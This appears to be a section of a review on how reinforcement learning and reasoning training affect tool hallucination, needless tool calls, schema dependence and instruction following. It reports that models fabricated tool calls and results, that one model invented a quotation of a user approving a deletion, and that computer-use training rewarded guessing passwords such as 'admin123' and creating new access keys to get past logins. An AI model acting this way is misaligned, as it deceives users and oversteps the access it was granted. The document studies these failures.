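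More recent system cards include direct tests of how models respond when a tool is missing. Anthropic's 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview reports results for 500 requests that required tools the model did not have, such as requests to run code, read a file or query a database. Earlier Claude models frequently fabricated both a tool call and its result. Mythos Preview usually stated that it lacked the tool and offered an alternative, such as a command the user could run.

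*Honesty & Hallucinations*, an outside summary of the card, gives the figures from the card's chart as rates of honest responses, which correspond to hallucination rates of 15.2% for Mythos Preview, 38.2% for Claude Haiku 4.5, 64.9% for Opus 4.5 and 74.0% for Opus 4.6. Anthropic had selected prompts on which Opus 4.6 tended to hallucinate, which inflates that model's rate and probably, to a lesser degree, the rates of models trained in similar ways. None of the figures is an estimate of hallucination rates in everyday use.

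Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, two versions of one model released in September, reports further improvement, with the model inventing inputs and falsely claiming to have completed tasks less often than earlier models did. It still fabricates in some cases. During internal use, for example, a deletion required the user's explicit approval, and the model made up a quotation in which the user approved it. Anthropic found the model circumventing restrictions in fewer than 0.01% of monitored completions.

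However, this model abstained less often than Mythos 5 on factual questions and gave more correct and more incorrect answers, much as o3 did compared with o1. Admitting to not knowing a fact and admitting to not having a tool are therefore at least partly separate habits, and a developer can improve one without improving the other.

### How SimpleToolHalluBench measures invented tools

Comparisons between commercial models cannot show what training does, because too much changes between releases. *The Reasoning Trap* (Yin, Sha and colleagues, 2025) reports controlled experiments that tested whether improving a model's reasoning also makes it invent tools more often.

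SimpleToolHalluBench consists of requests that a model cannot fulfil with the tools available to it. To build it, the researchers took 349 tools from an earlier safety benchmark, in areas such as transport, finance and health care, and had GPT-4o write two requests for each. Human reviewers then removed requests that a model could partly answer from general knowledge, which left 296 tools.

In the no-tool task, the request names a tool, but the model has none, and its whole system prompt is "You are a helpful assistant." In the distractor task, the request describes a need without naming a tool, and the model has one tool that cannot meet it, such as a calculator for a question about the weather. In both tasks, the model should admit that it lacks the necessary tool. Another model, DeepSeek-R1, judges the responses, and the hallucination rate is the share it marks as hallucinated. Yin and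 colleagues checked some of its judgements by hand and agreed with the vast majority.

When asked to use a tool to find the address of the Blue Elephant Restaurant, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small general model from Alibaba, claimed to have used it and gave the address as "123 Delicious St, Foodville, USA". When asked for reviews of another restaurant, it said it had no direct access to such a tool and suggested review sites instead. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct is not a reasoning model, and it hallucinated in 34.8% of no-tool cases before any further training. The behaviour can therefore occur without RL for reasoning, although such RL can make it more common.

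The benchmark's hallucination rates include more than invented tools, because the judge also marks a response as a hallucination if the model answers the question directly or tries to build its own tool. In the no-tool task, the user's request presupposes that the tool exists, so a model may be deferring to the user. In the distractor task, the system prompt gives long instructions for calling tools and states that the model needs to call them, though it adds "if needed". This may be why Llama3.1-8B-Instruct, an ordinary conversational model, hallucinated in 99.7% of distractor cases.

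### Training on tools and training on mathematics

In their first experiment, Yin and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with ReCall, a method that applies GRPO to tasks requiring several tool calls. The tasks came from SynTool, a synthetic dataset that provides the tools needed to solve each task. The model reasons, calls a tool, reads the result and continues until it has an answer. The reward depends only on the outcome.

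They saved a checkpoint every 100 steps and ran the benchmark on each. Over the run, the reward on SynTool's validation tasks rose from 0.22 to 0.45. The hallucination rate rose from 34.8% to 90.2% with no tool available and from 54.7% to 100% with a distractor. The model also became better at using real tools, as its score on a separate multi-turn tool-use test rose from 13.6 to 23.5. Its instruction-following scores, covered in the section after next, changed little.

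The counting rule for GRPO suggests one reason. Every SynTool task is solvable with the tools provided, so an attempt that declines always fails. Suppose that four of eight attempts succeed and two of the four failures are refusals. The push on refusing is then

4 × (0/4 − 2/4) = −2

No SynTool task can push in the other direction, because refusing never appears in a successful attempt.

The second experiment took tools out of the training. Yin and colleagues applied GRPO to GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and the hallucination rates on both benchmark tasks still rose as the model's accuracy improved. The rise after tool training was therefore probably more than an overlearned habit of calling tools. (Excessive use of tools that do exist is a separate problem, covered in the next section.)

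The counting rule explains the mathematics result less well, because a model rarely refuses a school mathematics problem and so GRPO has few refusals to penalise. Yin and colleagues suggest that rewarding confident step-by-step reasoning teaches a general tendency to fill gaps with plausible content. Ravikumar (2026), in *The Missing "I Don't Know"*, argues that the model learns always to produce an answer and carries this over to requests it should decline. Alternatively, a long run on narrow data may have weakened what the model learned about declining during its original post-training, whether or not the data required reasoning. Training for equally long on mathematics without written reasoning would help to separate these explanations.

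### Changes inside the mathematics-trained model

To see why mathematics training affected tool requests, Yin and colleagues compared the model's internal activity before and after it. A language model processes text through a stack of layers, each of which turns the text into long lists of numbers called activations. The comparison used centred kernel alignment (CKA), which measures whether a layer still arranges a set of inputs in the same way relative to one another:

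CKA = HSIC(K, L) / √(HSIC(K, K) × HSIC(L, L))

Here K is a table of similarities between every pair of inputs before training, L is the same table after training, and HSIC measures how closely the two tables correspond. A CKA of 1 means the arrangement of the inputs is unchanged, and 0 means the two arrangements have nothing in common.

CKA stayed above 0.9 in every layer for mathematics problems but fell below 0.75 in the early and middle layers for the benchmark's tool requests. Yin and colleagues call this a collapse and describe the damage to tool use as collateral. But the model had been trained on mathematics, and tool requests were unfamiliar. Representations of other unfamiliar inputs, such as history questions, might have shifted just as much. Without a test of such inputs, the result does not show that the change was specific to tools.

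Their analysis of the tool-trained model weakens the explanation further. After training on SynTool, CKA fell to about 0.86–0.88 in the first few layers for both SynTool requests and mathematics problems, and the two curves stayed close together. Tool training therefore did not preserve the model's handling of tool requests, although the pattern from mathematics training would suggest that it should. The early drop was also smaller than the one after mathematics training, even though the tool-trained model invented tools almost every time. A larger internal shift therefore does not seem to mean more hallucination, though the two measurements used different sets of tool requests, so their sizes are only roughly comparable.

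Yin and colleagues also trained simple classifiers to tell from the activations whether a response would be correct or hallucinated. The classifiers did best on the residual stream, the running total to which each layer adds its output. From layer 20 onward, their accuracy there was more than 14 percentage points above the 50% expected from guessing. On the outputs of the attention and MLP components, which make up each layer, the average gain was only 2 and 4 points. This weak signal shows where the two kinds of response become distinguishable but doesn't explain why they diverge. To find the cause, researchers would need to change the activations and check whether the model then stops inventing tools. Yin and colleagues acknowledge that their analysis is not a complete causal account.

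### Reasoning models compared with their ordinary counterparts

Yin and colleagues then made eight comparisons between models with and without reasoning. In two, the reasoning model had been trained on DeepSeek-R1's outputs, a process called distillation. Two others each used a single Qwen3 model with a "thinking" mode that the user can switch on or off. The remaining four compared a developer's ordinary model with its reasoning version.

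| Model | Type of comparison | No tool: without → with reasoning | Distractor: without → with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | Distilled from R1 | 34.8% → 74.3% | 54.7% → 78.7% |
| Llama3.1-8B | Distilled from R1 | 62.5% → 96.3% | 99.7% → 100% |
| Qwen3-8B | Thinking switched on | 4.1% → 5.4% | 36.2% → 56.8% |
| Qwen3-32B | Thinking switched on | 5.1% → 8.8% | 46.6% → 50.7% |
| Qwen3-4B (2507) | Reasoning version | 3.4% → 29.4% | 24.0% → 32.1% |
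| Qwen3-235B (2507) | Reasoning version | 3.7% → 6.1% | 23.3% → 30.7% |
| DeepSeek V3 and R1 | Reasoning version | 10.8% → 17.6% | 33.8% → 42.6% |
| Kimi K2 | Reasoning version | 1.0% → 4.4% | 15.5% → 21.3% |

The rate rises in every row on both tasks. If reasoning made no difference and the rows were independent, eight rises out of eight on one task would occur by chance about once in 256 times. The rows are not fully independent, since half involve Qwen3, but chance still seems an unlikely explanation. The size of the effect varies greatly. Kimi K2's reasoning version invents tools far less often than Qwen2.5-7B does without reasoning, so the choice of model matters much more than whether it reasons.

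The large jumps for the distilled models are the least reliable evidence. DeepSeek built its 7B distilled model on Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a mathematics model, not the Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct used in the comparison. It built its distilled Llama model on the base version rather than the conversational one. The distilled models therefore lack some of the post-training that could have taught their counterparts to decline, and that difference alone might produce a large gap.

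Switching thinking on and off is a much cleaner comparison because the weights are identical, which separates the effect of writing out reasoning from the effect of training. With no tool available, Qwen3-8B hallucinated in about 16 of 296 requests with thinking on (5.4%) and about 12 with it off (4.1%), a difference that chance could easily produce. With a distractor, there were about 61 more hallucinations with thinking on, far more than chance would explain. But the benchmark's distractor prompt tells reasoning models, and not ordinary ones, to think before calling functions, so some of the rise may come from that wording.

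Another benchmark had a similar result. According to Ravikumar, AbstentionBench (Kirichenko and colleagues, 2025) covers 20 datasets of questions that a model should sometimes decline, and found that reasoning training worsened abstention by 24% on average. That average comes from only two pairs of models, and it concerns declining in general rather than how models respond to missing tools.

### Whether reasoning or RL is to blame

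Yin and colleagues ran an ablation, an experiment that removes one component to see what it contributes. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on SynTool twice, with the same data, reward function and settings. In one run the model had to write out its reasoning before acting, and in the other it called tools directly. With no tool available, the hallucination rate rose from 34.8% to 41.4% in the run without reasoning and to 90.2% in the run with it. With a distractor, the rates were 63.6% and 100%, respectively. Yin and colleagues conclude that the increase is most closely associated with the reasoning step, not with RL in general.

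But the two runs also differed in how much the model learned. Its reward rose from 0.22 to 0.28 without reasoning and to 0.45 with it, nearly four times the gain. If hallucination increases as a model gets better at tool tasks, the reasoning run would have ended with a higher hallucination rate even if reasoning had no separate effect. Extrapolating linearly from the run without reasoning to a reward of 0.45 gives a rate of about 60%, well below the reasoning run's 90.2%. However, the relationship may not be linear, and there was only one run of each kind.

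The fairest comparison would be at equal reward. The reasoning run's reward passed 0.28 before reaching 0.45, and Yin and colleagues saved checkpoints along the way. A rate near 41% when reward was about 0.28 would suggest that the amount of learning matters, while a rate near 90% would support their conclusion.

The ablation also lacks a fourth condition, in which the model writes out its reasoning without any further RL. The closest comparison is Qwen3's thinking switch, which made little difference when no tool was available. RL without reasoning also had a small effect. The large rise appeared only when RL rewarded the outcomes of written reasoning, so blaming reasoning instead of RL is misleading. The evidence fits a combined effect better, perhaps because reasoning lets the model learn far more from RL.

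### Prompting and preference training

Yin and colleagues tried two remedies on the tool-trained model. They first added "You must not use any tools that are not explicitly provided to you" to the system prompt. With no tool available, the hallucination rate fell from 90.2% to 87.5%, a difference of about eight requests in 296, which could be due to chance. With a distractor, the rate fell from 100% to 98.9%.

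Prompting clearly failed here by the first section's test for persistence, but they tried only one wording. The instruction forbids something without saying what to do instead, and in the no-tool task it conflicts with the user's explicit request to use a named tool. An instruction to say when a tool is missing might have worked better.

They then applied DPO to pairs of better and worse responses. In some pairs the necessary tool was missing, and the better response admitted this while the worse one made up a tool and its output. In others the tool was available, and the better response used it while the worse one refused. The second kind of pair was meant to stop the model from learning to refuse everything.

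DPO lowered the hallucination rates to 55.8% and 71.4%, but it also lowered the reward on SynTool from 0.45 to 0.34. It reversed a little over 60% of the increase in hallucination and almost half of the reward gained from RL. The model still invented tools more often than it had before RL.

| Version of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | SynTool reward | No tool | Distractor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.22 | 34.8% | 54.7% |
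| RL without reasoning | 0.28 | 41.4% | 63.6% |
| RL with reasoning, then DPO | 0.34 | 55.8% | 71.4% |
| RL with reasoning, plus the instruction | 0.44 | 87.5% | 98.9% |
| RL with reasoning | 0.45 | 90.2% | 100% |

Both hallucination rates rise with each increase in reward across the versions, including the one trained without reasoning. We would expect this if the rates depended mostly on how strongly the model had learned to pursue tool tasks, whether or not it reasoned. The table cannot prove this because its last three rows come from a single RL run, but it weakens the case for reasoning as a separate cause.

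Yin and colleagues go too far in describing the loss of usefulness as unavoidable. They base this on one DPO run on one small model, and they note that they did not test other remedies, such as different rewards. In Anthropic's test, Claude Mythos Preview invented tools less often than its less capable predecessors. Reliability and capability can evidently improve together, although the comparison does not show which part of the training achieved this.

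### Rewarding a model for declining

DPO was an attempt to restore the habit of declining to answer after RL had weakened it. Another approach is to change the reward so that RL does not weaken the habit in the first place. The usual reward gives 1 for a correct answer and 0 for everything else, so declining never earns more than a guess. A three-way reward scores declining differently from a wrong answer.

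Suppose a correct answer scores 1, declining scores 0 and a wrong answer scores −1. A model with probability p of being right has an expected score of p − (1 − p), or 2p − 1, if it answers, so answering is better than declining only when p is above one half. If a wrong answer instead scores −w, the threshold is w / (1 + w), which is 75% when w is 3.

The change matters most for requests that the model cannot fulfil. Suppose the model attempts one such request eight times, inventing a result seven times and declining once. Under the usual scheme, all eight attempts earn 0, so the model learns nothing from them under GRPO. Under the three-way reward, the inventions earn −1 and the refusal earns 0, which gives the refusal an advantage of about 2.65, the same as the usual scheme gives a single correct answer among eight. The change only helps if the training data include such requests, and SynTool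 excludes them by design.

Ravikumar lists several groups that have trained models with three-way rewards, including Wei and colleagues (2025) and Zhai and colleagues (2026), but argues that such work will remain isolated while the best-known benchmarks give no credit for declining to answer. On a multiple-choice test with four options, a random guess earns a quarter of a point on average and declining earns nothing. Developers who use such scores to choose between versions of a model will tend to pick the one that guesses. Ravikumar wants benchmarks to score abstentions separately, and cites an index by Jackson and colleagues (2025) that gives credit for abstaining. Only three of the 36 models on that index scored above zero.

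Ravikumar also cites a theorem by Bastounis and colleagues (2024). According to the theorem, a system that always answers, and that reasons consistently across different wordings of the same problem, must be wrong infinitely often on some classes of problems, including some in basic arithmetic. A system can avoid this only if it can say "I don't know". Ravikumar concedes that current models lack the consistency the theorem assumes. The theorem therefore supports abstention in principle but does not explain why o3 or Qwen invented tools.

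A model rewarded for declining factual questions may still invent tools, since the two habits changed so differently in Claude Mythos 5.1. Too large a reward for declining could also make the model refuse tasks it could do, which Yin and colleagues' second kind of DPO pair was meant to prevent. A useful trial would repeat the SynTool run with some of the necessary tools removed and a reward for noticing that they are missing, then measure both hallucination and success on solvable tasks.

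Training can also accidentally reward models for proceeding with a task instead of declining it. Anthropic found that a small fraction of the tasks used to train Mythos 5.1 to operate a computer opened on a login screen without supplying a password. Attempts that guessed common credentials, such as "admin" and "admin123", earned more reward, and in extreme cases the model created new access keys to get past the login. When Anthropic tested its models on other computer tasks, every model tried to guess credentials in every attempt. Anthropic interprets this as a habit that had spread widely from the flawed tasks, although the test included no model without the habit for comparison. Anthropic removed the flawed tasks from later training runs.

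## Fixed habits in choosing and calling tools

Models can also form habits with tools that do exist. An agent may run a program to add two small numbers, keep calling a search tool that has stopped working, or use its tools well only when they look the way they did in training. RL is a plausible cause, because a grader that checks only the final answer does not penalize wasted calls. Experiments that follow models through training show that RL often, but not always, raises the number of calls. For several other habits, researchers have tested only released models, so the role of RL is unknown.

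### How a wasted call earns credit

Suppose a model has to find the population of the town where a film's director was born. It looks up the film, repeats that search in different words, looks up the director, opens a page of reviews, and looks up the town. Its answer is right, but the repeated search and the reviews contributed nothing to it.

If half of the rollouts in the group are correct, GRPO gives this one an advantage of +1 on all five calls. A rollout that found the answer with only the three useful calls would also get +1, so GRPO does not favour the shorter route. Fang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) point out in *ToolCompass* that a model trained this way learns wasteful calls along with useful ones.

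By the counting rule from the first section, GRPO can even discourage useful calls if they are more common in failed rollouts. *When Credit Turns Against Tools* (2026) derives the net credit for tool calls in a version of GRPO for tasks with many turns. Its sign is the sign of

(tool tokens per turn in correct rollouts) − (tool tokens per turn in wrong rollouts)

In an experiment with a small Qwen model on mathematics, this difference was negative. The model tended to call its tool again after a call failed, and rollouts with wrong answers contained more of these retries. GRPO penalised every call in those rollouts, including retries that had worked. Accuracy rose at first, then fell below that of a reference model without tools. The model used its tool about as often as before, but a smaller share of the calls ran successfully.

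Shared credit therefore doesn't always lead to more tool calls, but it can preserve the habit of calling once nearly every rollout includes one. *Learning When Not to Act* (Chen, Tang and colleagues, 2026) found that existing algorithms often produce very few rollouts without a tool call. If all eight rollouts in a group call a tool, calling is equally common among the right and wrong answers, so the counting rule gives a push of zero. The group then provides no evidence that the model could have managed without the tool.

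### Call rates before and after RL

The largest measured rise in tool calls comes from Zeng, You and colleagues (2026), in *The Tool-Overuse Illusion*. They trained Qwen2.5 models to solve mathematics problems with Python, first with SFT and then with RL that rewarded only correct answers. During RL, the 7B model went from 2.2 to 6.8 rounds of tool calls per competition problem. To estimate how many calls a problem could reasonably need, they sampled 1,024 attempts from the model before RL. The trained models consistently exceeded this estimate.

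The extra calls may have been useful, since the model was also solving more problems. To test the reward's role, Zeng and colleagues continued training with a penalty of 0.05 per call on correct answers. Averaged over three benchmarks, the 7B model's calls fell from 5.1 to 1.7, while its accuracy fell by only 1.1 percentage points, so most of the extra calls had added little to accuracy. The 32B model's calls fell from about 2.8 to 1.1, and its accuracy rose slightly.

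The penalty works by making small gains in accuracy not worth a tool call. Correct answers score 1 minus the penalty, and wrong answers score −1. A model that is right 90% of the time without a tool has an expected score of 0.8. Making one call improves on that only if it raises the chance of a correct answer above 92.3%. Without the penalty, any increase in that chance would be enough.

Other before-and-after comparisons are more mixed:

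- Chen and colleagues compared prompted models with models trained by GRPO. On questions that require looking up facts, a 3B model's average rose from 1.49 to 2.54 calls. On GSM8K's school mathematics problems, a 7B model made 1.08 calls both before and after training, while its accuracy rose from 64.6% to 90.8%.
- Xu and Wang (2026), in *Learning to Use Tools*, gave a model a calculator for number puzzles and rewarded only the final answer. Calls rose from below one to about one per attempt. The best algorithm raised first-attempt accuracy from 35.8% to 66.0%, so the extra calls probably helped. With GRPO, however, both the reward and tool use collapsed after about 30 steps.
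- Dong, Sahin and colleagues (2026), in *Visual Reasoning through Tool-supervised Reinforcement Learning*, first rewarded a model for using image tools correctly, then removed that reward and scored only its answers. It continued to make three to five calls per question, whereas a model trained only on answers made about one.

The model trained by Dong and colleagues shows that a habit of calling tools can persist after the reward that produced it is gone, at least when the calls remain useful. They wanted the model to use tools, so its habit is not an artifact.

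Comparisons between released models are much weaker evidence. Zeng and colleagues report that models trained with RL for tool use called tools 65% more often on simple problems than ordinary open models did. But one of the four RL-trained models, ReTool-32B, accounts for nearly all of the gap, with 3.09 calls per problem. The other three average 0.87, almost the same as the 0.86 for ordinary models.

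### Why models call tools they do not need

One explanation is that models misjudge what they know. Zeng and colleagues gave each model 1,024 attempts at each question without tools, then let it use tools. The models did not make fewer calls on questions they answered more accurately without tools. Qwen3-8B averaged 2.2 calls on questions it answered correctly more than 90% of the time without them.

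Cheng, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Model-Adaptive Tool Necessity Reveals the Knowing-Doing Gap in LLM Tool Use*, place the failure later, between recognising that a tool is unnecessary and acting on it. They defined a tool as unnecessary for a particular model if the model answered correctly in all ten attempts without it. By this standard, four released models made the wrong choice in 26.5% to 54.0% of arithmetic problems. The errors went in both directions:

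| Model | Called a calculator it did not need | Did not call a calculator it needed |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 38.2% | 3.5% |
| Qwen3-4B | 12.0% | 14.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 8.4% | 30.1% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 15.0% | 39.0% |

Cheng and colleagues trained a probe to predict from a model's activations whether the model needed a tool. The probe was often right even when the model chose wrongly whether to call one. A second probe predicted whether the model would make a call, and the two probes used nearly unrelated directions in the activations just before the model began to answer.

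The two accounts are compatible. Zeng and colleagues inferred misjudgement from behaviour, and a model that has accurate information about its own ability but doesn't use it would behave the same way. However, the probe may not be detecting anything like a belief. Longer arithmetic expressions are harder, so it could be detecting problem length. It also worked less well on factual questions, where difficulty is less visible.

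Qwen3-8B's wrong choices on arithmetic fell from 41.6% to 9.4% when the probe was used to force or block tool calls. This drop follows almost directly from the probe's accuracy, because its output now determined the choice. Neither account shows that RL created the problem, since Cheng and colleagues tested only released models and Zeng and colleagues did not repeat the 1,024-attempt analysis before and after RL.

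### Training models to make fewer calls

A flat penalty for each call is the simplest remedy, but it can also discourage useful calls. In Zeng and colleagues' experiment, the 7B model's accuracy on the 2024 competition problems fell from 40.0% to 35.8%, a drop of about ten answers out of 240. Its accuracy rose slightly on the other two benchmarks.

Chen and colleagues tried to penalise only the calls that a model could do without. In their method, EAPO, at least two of the 16 rollouts for each question must not use tools, which provides the comparison that ordinary training lacks. The method then reduces the reward for extra calls, mostly on easy questions. If d is the share of rollouts that failed, the adjusted reward is

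reward × [d + (1 − d) × e^(−β × extra calls)]

Here β sets the strength of the penalty, and "extra calls" means calls beyond the fewest in any correct rollout. If 14 of the 16 rollouts fail, d is 0.875, so a correct answer keeps at least 87.5% of its reward no matter how many calls it took. If none fail, the penalty applies in full.

Compared with GRPO, EAPO reduced average calls by 18% to 25% across three models and improved performance. For the 7B model, nearly all of the reduction came from fewer searches on factual questions. The model still habitually ran Python on school mathematics, making 1.01 calls per GSM8K problem, down from 1.08, even though the original model solved 90.2% of these problems without any tool.

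Making fewer calls can also leave a model less able to explore tools it has never used. Fang and colleagues tested MatchTIR, a method that rewards calls for matching a known correct sequence, on applications that the model had not seen in training. It made far fewer calls than GRPO but completed fewer tasks. Their method, ToolCompass, does not penalise calls. It trains the model to form similar representations of tools that share a function, such as the search tools of a shop and a music service. With a 9B model, this raised success on unseen tools from 61.2% to 70.0% and shortened the rollouts. However, someone must label the function of every training tool.

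Some needless tool calls come from the design of the reward. *Synthesize and Reward* (2026) gives credit for each call that matches a step in a reference solution. Without a penalty for extra calls, a model could raise its reward by trying more of them, so the method penalises calls beyond a limit that grows with the complexity of the task. Removing this penalty lowered performance by about nine points across three benchmarks.

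Another option is to grade individual calls. *Making Every Tool Call Count* (2026) separates calls whose results the model needed and used from calls that were redundant, off-goal, made with the wrong tool or had their results ignored. Its model was trained with rewards for necessary evidence, then given a new zoom tool without further training. Accuracy rose and the average number of calls fell on every set of visual questions, which suggests that the model had not simply become fixed on the tools it trained with.

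### An unneeded tool can suppress an answer

A tool can change a model's behaviour even if the model never calls it. Paturi, Kenzhebayev and colleagues (2026), in *When Tools Get in the Way*, asked six released models 500 questions that the models could answer from memory, with and without a related tool available. For example, they asked for the euro's currency code with a currency converter available. Correct answers fell from 98.2% without the tool to 63.5% with it.

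| Model | Correct without the tool | Correct with the tool available | Called the tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 99.4% | 23.4% | 7.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 99.6% | 59.4% | 19.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 99.8% | 65.6% | 26.0% |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 95.8% | 94.6% | 2.4% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 99.6% | 100.0% | 16.0% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 94.8% | 38.0% | 76.0% |

Flash-Lite rarely called the tool but usually failed to answer. Without a tool, it could identify an anemometer, but with a weather tool available, it replied that it could only provide weather information. The model seems to have treated the tool's purpose as a limit on what it was allowed to discuss. A one-sentence instruction about the tool's scope raised its score to 64.4% and recovered most of the lost answers across the six models. The instruction also made models use the tool somewhat less when they needed it.

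Zeng and colleagues also found that tools reduced accuracy on simple questions, but their comparison probably exaggerates the effect. They classed a question as simple if the model answered it correctly in at least half of its attempts without tools, and they appear to have used those same attempts as the no-tool baseline. Lucky attempts would therefore inflate that baseline. Paturi and colleagues avoided this problem by using the same full set of questions in both conditions.

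They did not test the models before RL, but one study of image tools tracked this kind of harm through training. In *What Does Vision Tool-Use Reinforcement Learning Really Learn?*, Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained two Qwen models to crop and zoom into images, and tested 21 checkpoints with and without the tool. Most of the improvement also appeared without the tool. RL also reduced the number of questions that the models answered correctly without the tool but got wrong when it was available, including cases where they did not call it. It did little to help the models use the tool to correct wrong answers.

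### Nine rewrites of the same tools

A model receives its tools as a schema, which lists their names, descriptions and arguments. Developers can write many different schemas for the same set of actions. In *Action-Space Shaping for LLM Agents*, Liu, Tan and colleagues (2026) tested whether models depend on a particular schema, a problem they call schema bias.

Nine operations rewrite the tool schemas. Two change the boundaries between tools, by merging several into one or splitting one into several. Four change a tool's appearance, by renaming it, removing its description, reordering its arguments or nesting them inside one another. The other three spread an action over several calls. For example, the transaction rewrite makes the model open a transaction, write each argument separately and then commit the result. A program translates every call back into the original actions, so the tasks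 and possible outcomes stay the same.

Liu and colleagues ran 2,748 tasks on 11 models. Success rates ranged from 0% to 97% depending on the schema, and the two closed models each varied by 32 percentage points. Changes in appearance usually had little effect. Merging all the functions in a domain into one tool lowered success by a median of 19 points across the nine open models, and the transaction rewrite lowered it to near zero for most older models.

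Some of these failures look like habit. Several older Qwen models succeeded much more often on merged tools when a program carried out incorrectly written calls according to their evident meaning. These calls specified the right action but still used the tool's original name. Other failures look more like an inability to manage several dependent calls.

Liu and colleagues compared Qwen3-4B before and after SFT and GRPO, training it on either the original schema alone or a mixture of seven schemas.

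| Schema | Before training | Instruction only | SFT, original schema | RL, original schema | RL, seven schemas |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 77% | – | 79% | 82% | 81% |
| All functions merged | 36% | 64% | 47% | 47% | 79% |
| Functions merged by class | 66% | 67% | 40% | 71% | 71% |
| Transaction | 28% | 34% | 18% | 30% | 62% |
| Look up the schema first | 7% | 52% | 2% | 13% | 75% |

In this experiment, RL on the original schema slightly improved performance on the other schemas, so it mostly failed to remove an existing bias rather than creating one. SFT on the original schema did create a new dependence on it. Success on that schema rose, but success on functions merged by class fell by 26 points.

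RL on mixed schemas was the most effective remedy. It worked on a given schema only if the training data included that schema, the training had no penalty for drifting from the starting model, and the environment rejected invalid calls. In a separate SFT experiment, gains carried over to new combinations of familiar changes but not to new kinds of change. A one-sentence explanation of the schema also helped greatly in two cases, so part of the original weakness was a default that a prompt could change.

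### When the reliable tool changes without notice

A habit can also form during a single session rather than in training. *Set-shifting Behavioral Test for Harnessed Agents* (Ye, 2026) adapted a psychological test in which people sort cards by a rule that changes without warning. An agent handled scheduling requests for 90 turns with three groups of tools that did the same job. Only one group worked at a time. The working group changed after turn 15 and could change again after turns 40 and 65. A call to a tool in the wrong group returned only a failure notice.

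Ye measured whether a model called the same combination of tool groups throughout each 25-turn window after a scheduled change. Xiaomi's open model mimo-v2.5 did so in 66% of windows, compared with 9% for GPT-5.5. Ye then added a prompt telling the agent to reuse the tool that last succeeded, switch groups as soon as that tool failed, and avoid mixing groups.

| Model | Windows with one routine | Tasks completed after first switch to an unused group | Accuracy, normal prompt | Accuracy, switching prompt |
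|---|---|---|---|---|
| mimo-v2.5 | 66% | 60% | .13 | .15 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 66% | 39% | .25 | .32 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 50% | 66% | .38 | .74 |
| GPT-5.5 | 9% | 87% | .14 | .86 |

A model that finds the working group and stays with it is following a fixed routine, so a fixed routine is not always a mistake. An agent can also complete every task and still have a low accuracy score, because the score multiplies the shares of calls that went to the working group in each window. An agent that sends half its calls there in all three windows scores .125.

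This is roughly what happened with GPT-5.5. It usually called the working tool group along with others, so it completed most tasks despite an accuracy of .14. Much of its gain under the new prompt therefore came from dropping redundant calls. The prompt also stopped it from missing the working group, which had happened in 18% of turns after a switch to a new group. For mimo-v2.5, that rate rose from 34% to 44% under the prompt.

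DeepSeek-V4-Pro showed clearer rigidity. In one session it kept using the first group through two changes. It noted in its reasoning that all the calls had failed, but then drafted an email using a time suggested by a time-zone tool. In another session, under the switching prompt, it tried all three groups in one turn, found the one that worked and kept using it.

Vague error messages do not seem to explain the problem. Ye reran part of the test with messages saying that a tool was temporarily unavailable, and accuracy barely changed for GPT-5.5 or DeepSeek-V4-Pro. However, these reruns covered only a few sessions. The models also behaved similarly in a second agent program.

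After a change, a model's behaviour depended on which groups of tools had worked earlier in the session. When Ye swapped the tools assigned to each role, GPT-5.5 still sent the smallest share of its calls to whichever group had never worked before. This suggests that the model learned the habit from the conversation rather than having a trained preference for particular tools. The tendency to settle into a routine may still come from training, since models with the same history behaved so differently. Ye tested only released models, so the results cannot show whether RL strengthened that tendency. For models that the prompt did not help, Ye suggests RL on multi-turn tool use as a possible remedy.

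## Loss of instruction following after reasoning training

Several of the remedies described so far are prompt instructions, which work only if the model follows them. Reasoning training may itself weaken instruction following. Researchers disagree about how large this effect is and which training stage is responsible, partly because they start from different models and test compliance on different tasks.

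### Checking instructions with a program

The best-known test, IFEval, has 541 prompts. Each contains one to three constraints of 25 types, such as a minimum word count, a required keyword or a ban on commas, and a short program checks each constraint. In one prompt, the user wants a name with several meanings for a fashion company. The model must put the name in double angle brackets and repeat the request before responding. The program can check the brackets and the repeated request, but not whether the name has several meanings. (Models that override the conditions of a problem, as opposed to rules about the form of an answer, are the subject of the next section.)

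*When Thinking Fails* (Li, Yu et al., 2025) reproduces two responses to this prompt from Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Without reasoning, the model used the brackets but began with an offer to help, which broke one of the two constraints. With reasoning, it satisfied both.

A response that meets half of a prompt's constraints scores 0% if the prompt counts only when the response meets all of them, and 50% if each constraint counts separately. Some researchers also use "loose" scoring, which forgives small formatting differences. Published IFEval scores for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct range from 62.4% in Yin and colleagues' work to 73.9% in *Beyond the Trade-off* by Ren, He and colleagues (2025). This spread is larger than most effects in dispute, so only comparisons within one study are reliable.

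ComplexBench has 1,150 harder instructions, which combine constraints in sequences, choices and nested conditions. A program cannot check all of these constraints, so a language model answers some of the scoring questions. A response that fails one constraint also fails any others that depend on it.

### MathIF: rules added to mathematics problems

IFEval consists mostly of everyday writing tasks, whereas much reasoning training uses mathematics. *Scaling Reasoning, Losing Control* (Fu, Gu et al., 2025) therefore introduced MathIF, which adds constraints to 420 mathematics problems ranging from primary school to competition level. A third of the prompts have one constraint, a third have two and a third have three. The constraints include word limits, a required language and a fixed closing phrase. The strict score counts a response only if it satisfies every constraint, while the soft score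 is the share of constraints satisfied.

Fu and colleagues tested 23 reasoning models. The best, Qwen3-14B, had a strict score of 50.71%, or 213 prompts. Model size predicted compliance poorly. Qwen3-4B scored 44.05%, while a 70B Llama model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 scored 41.43%.

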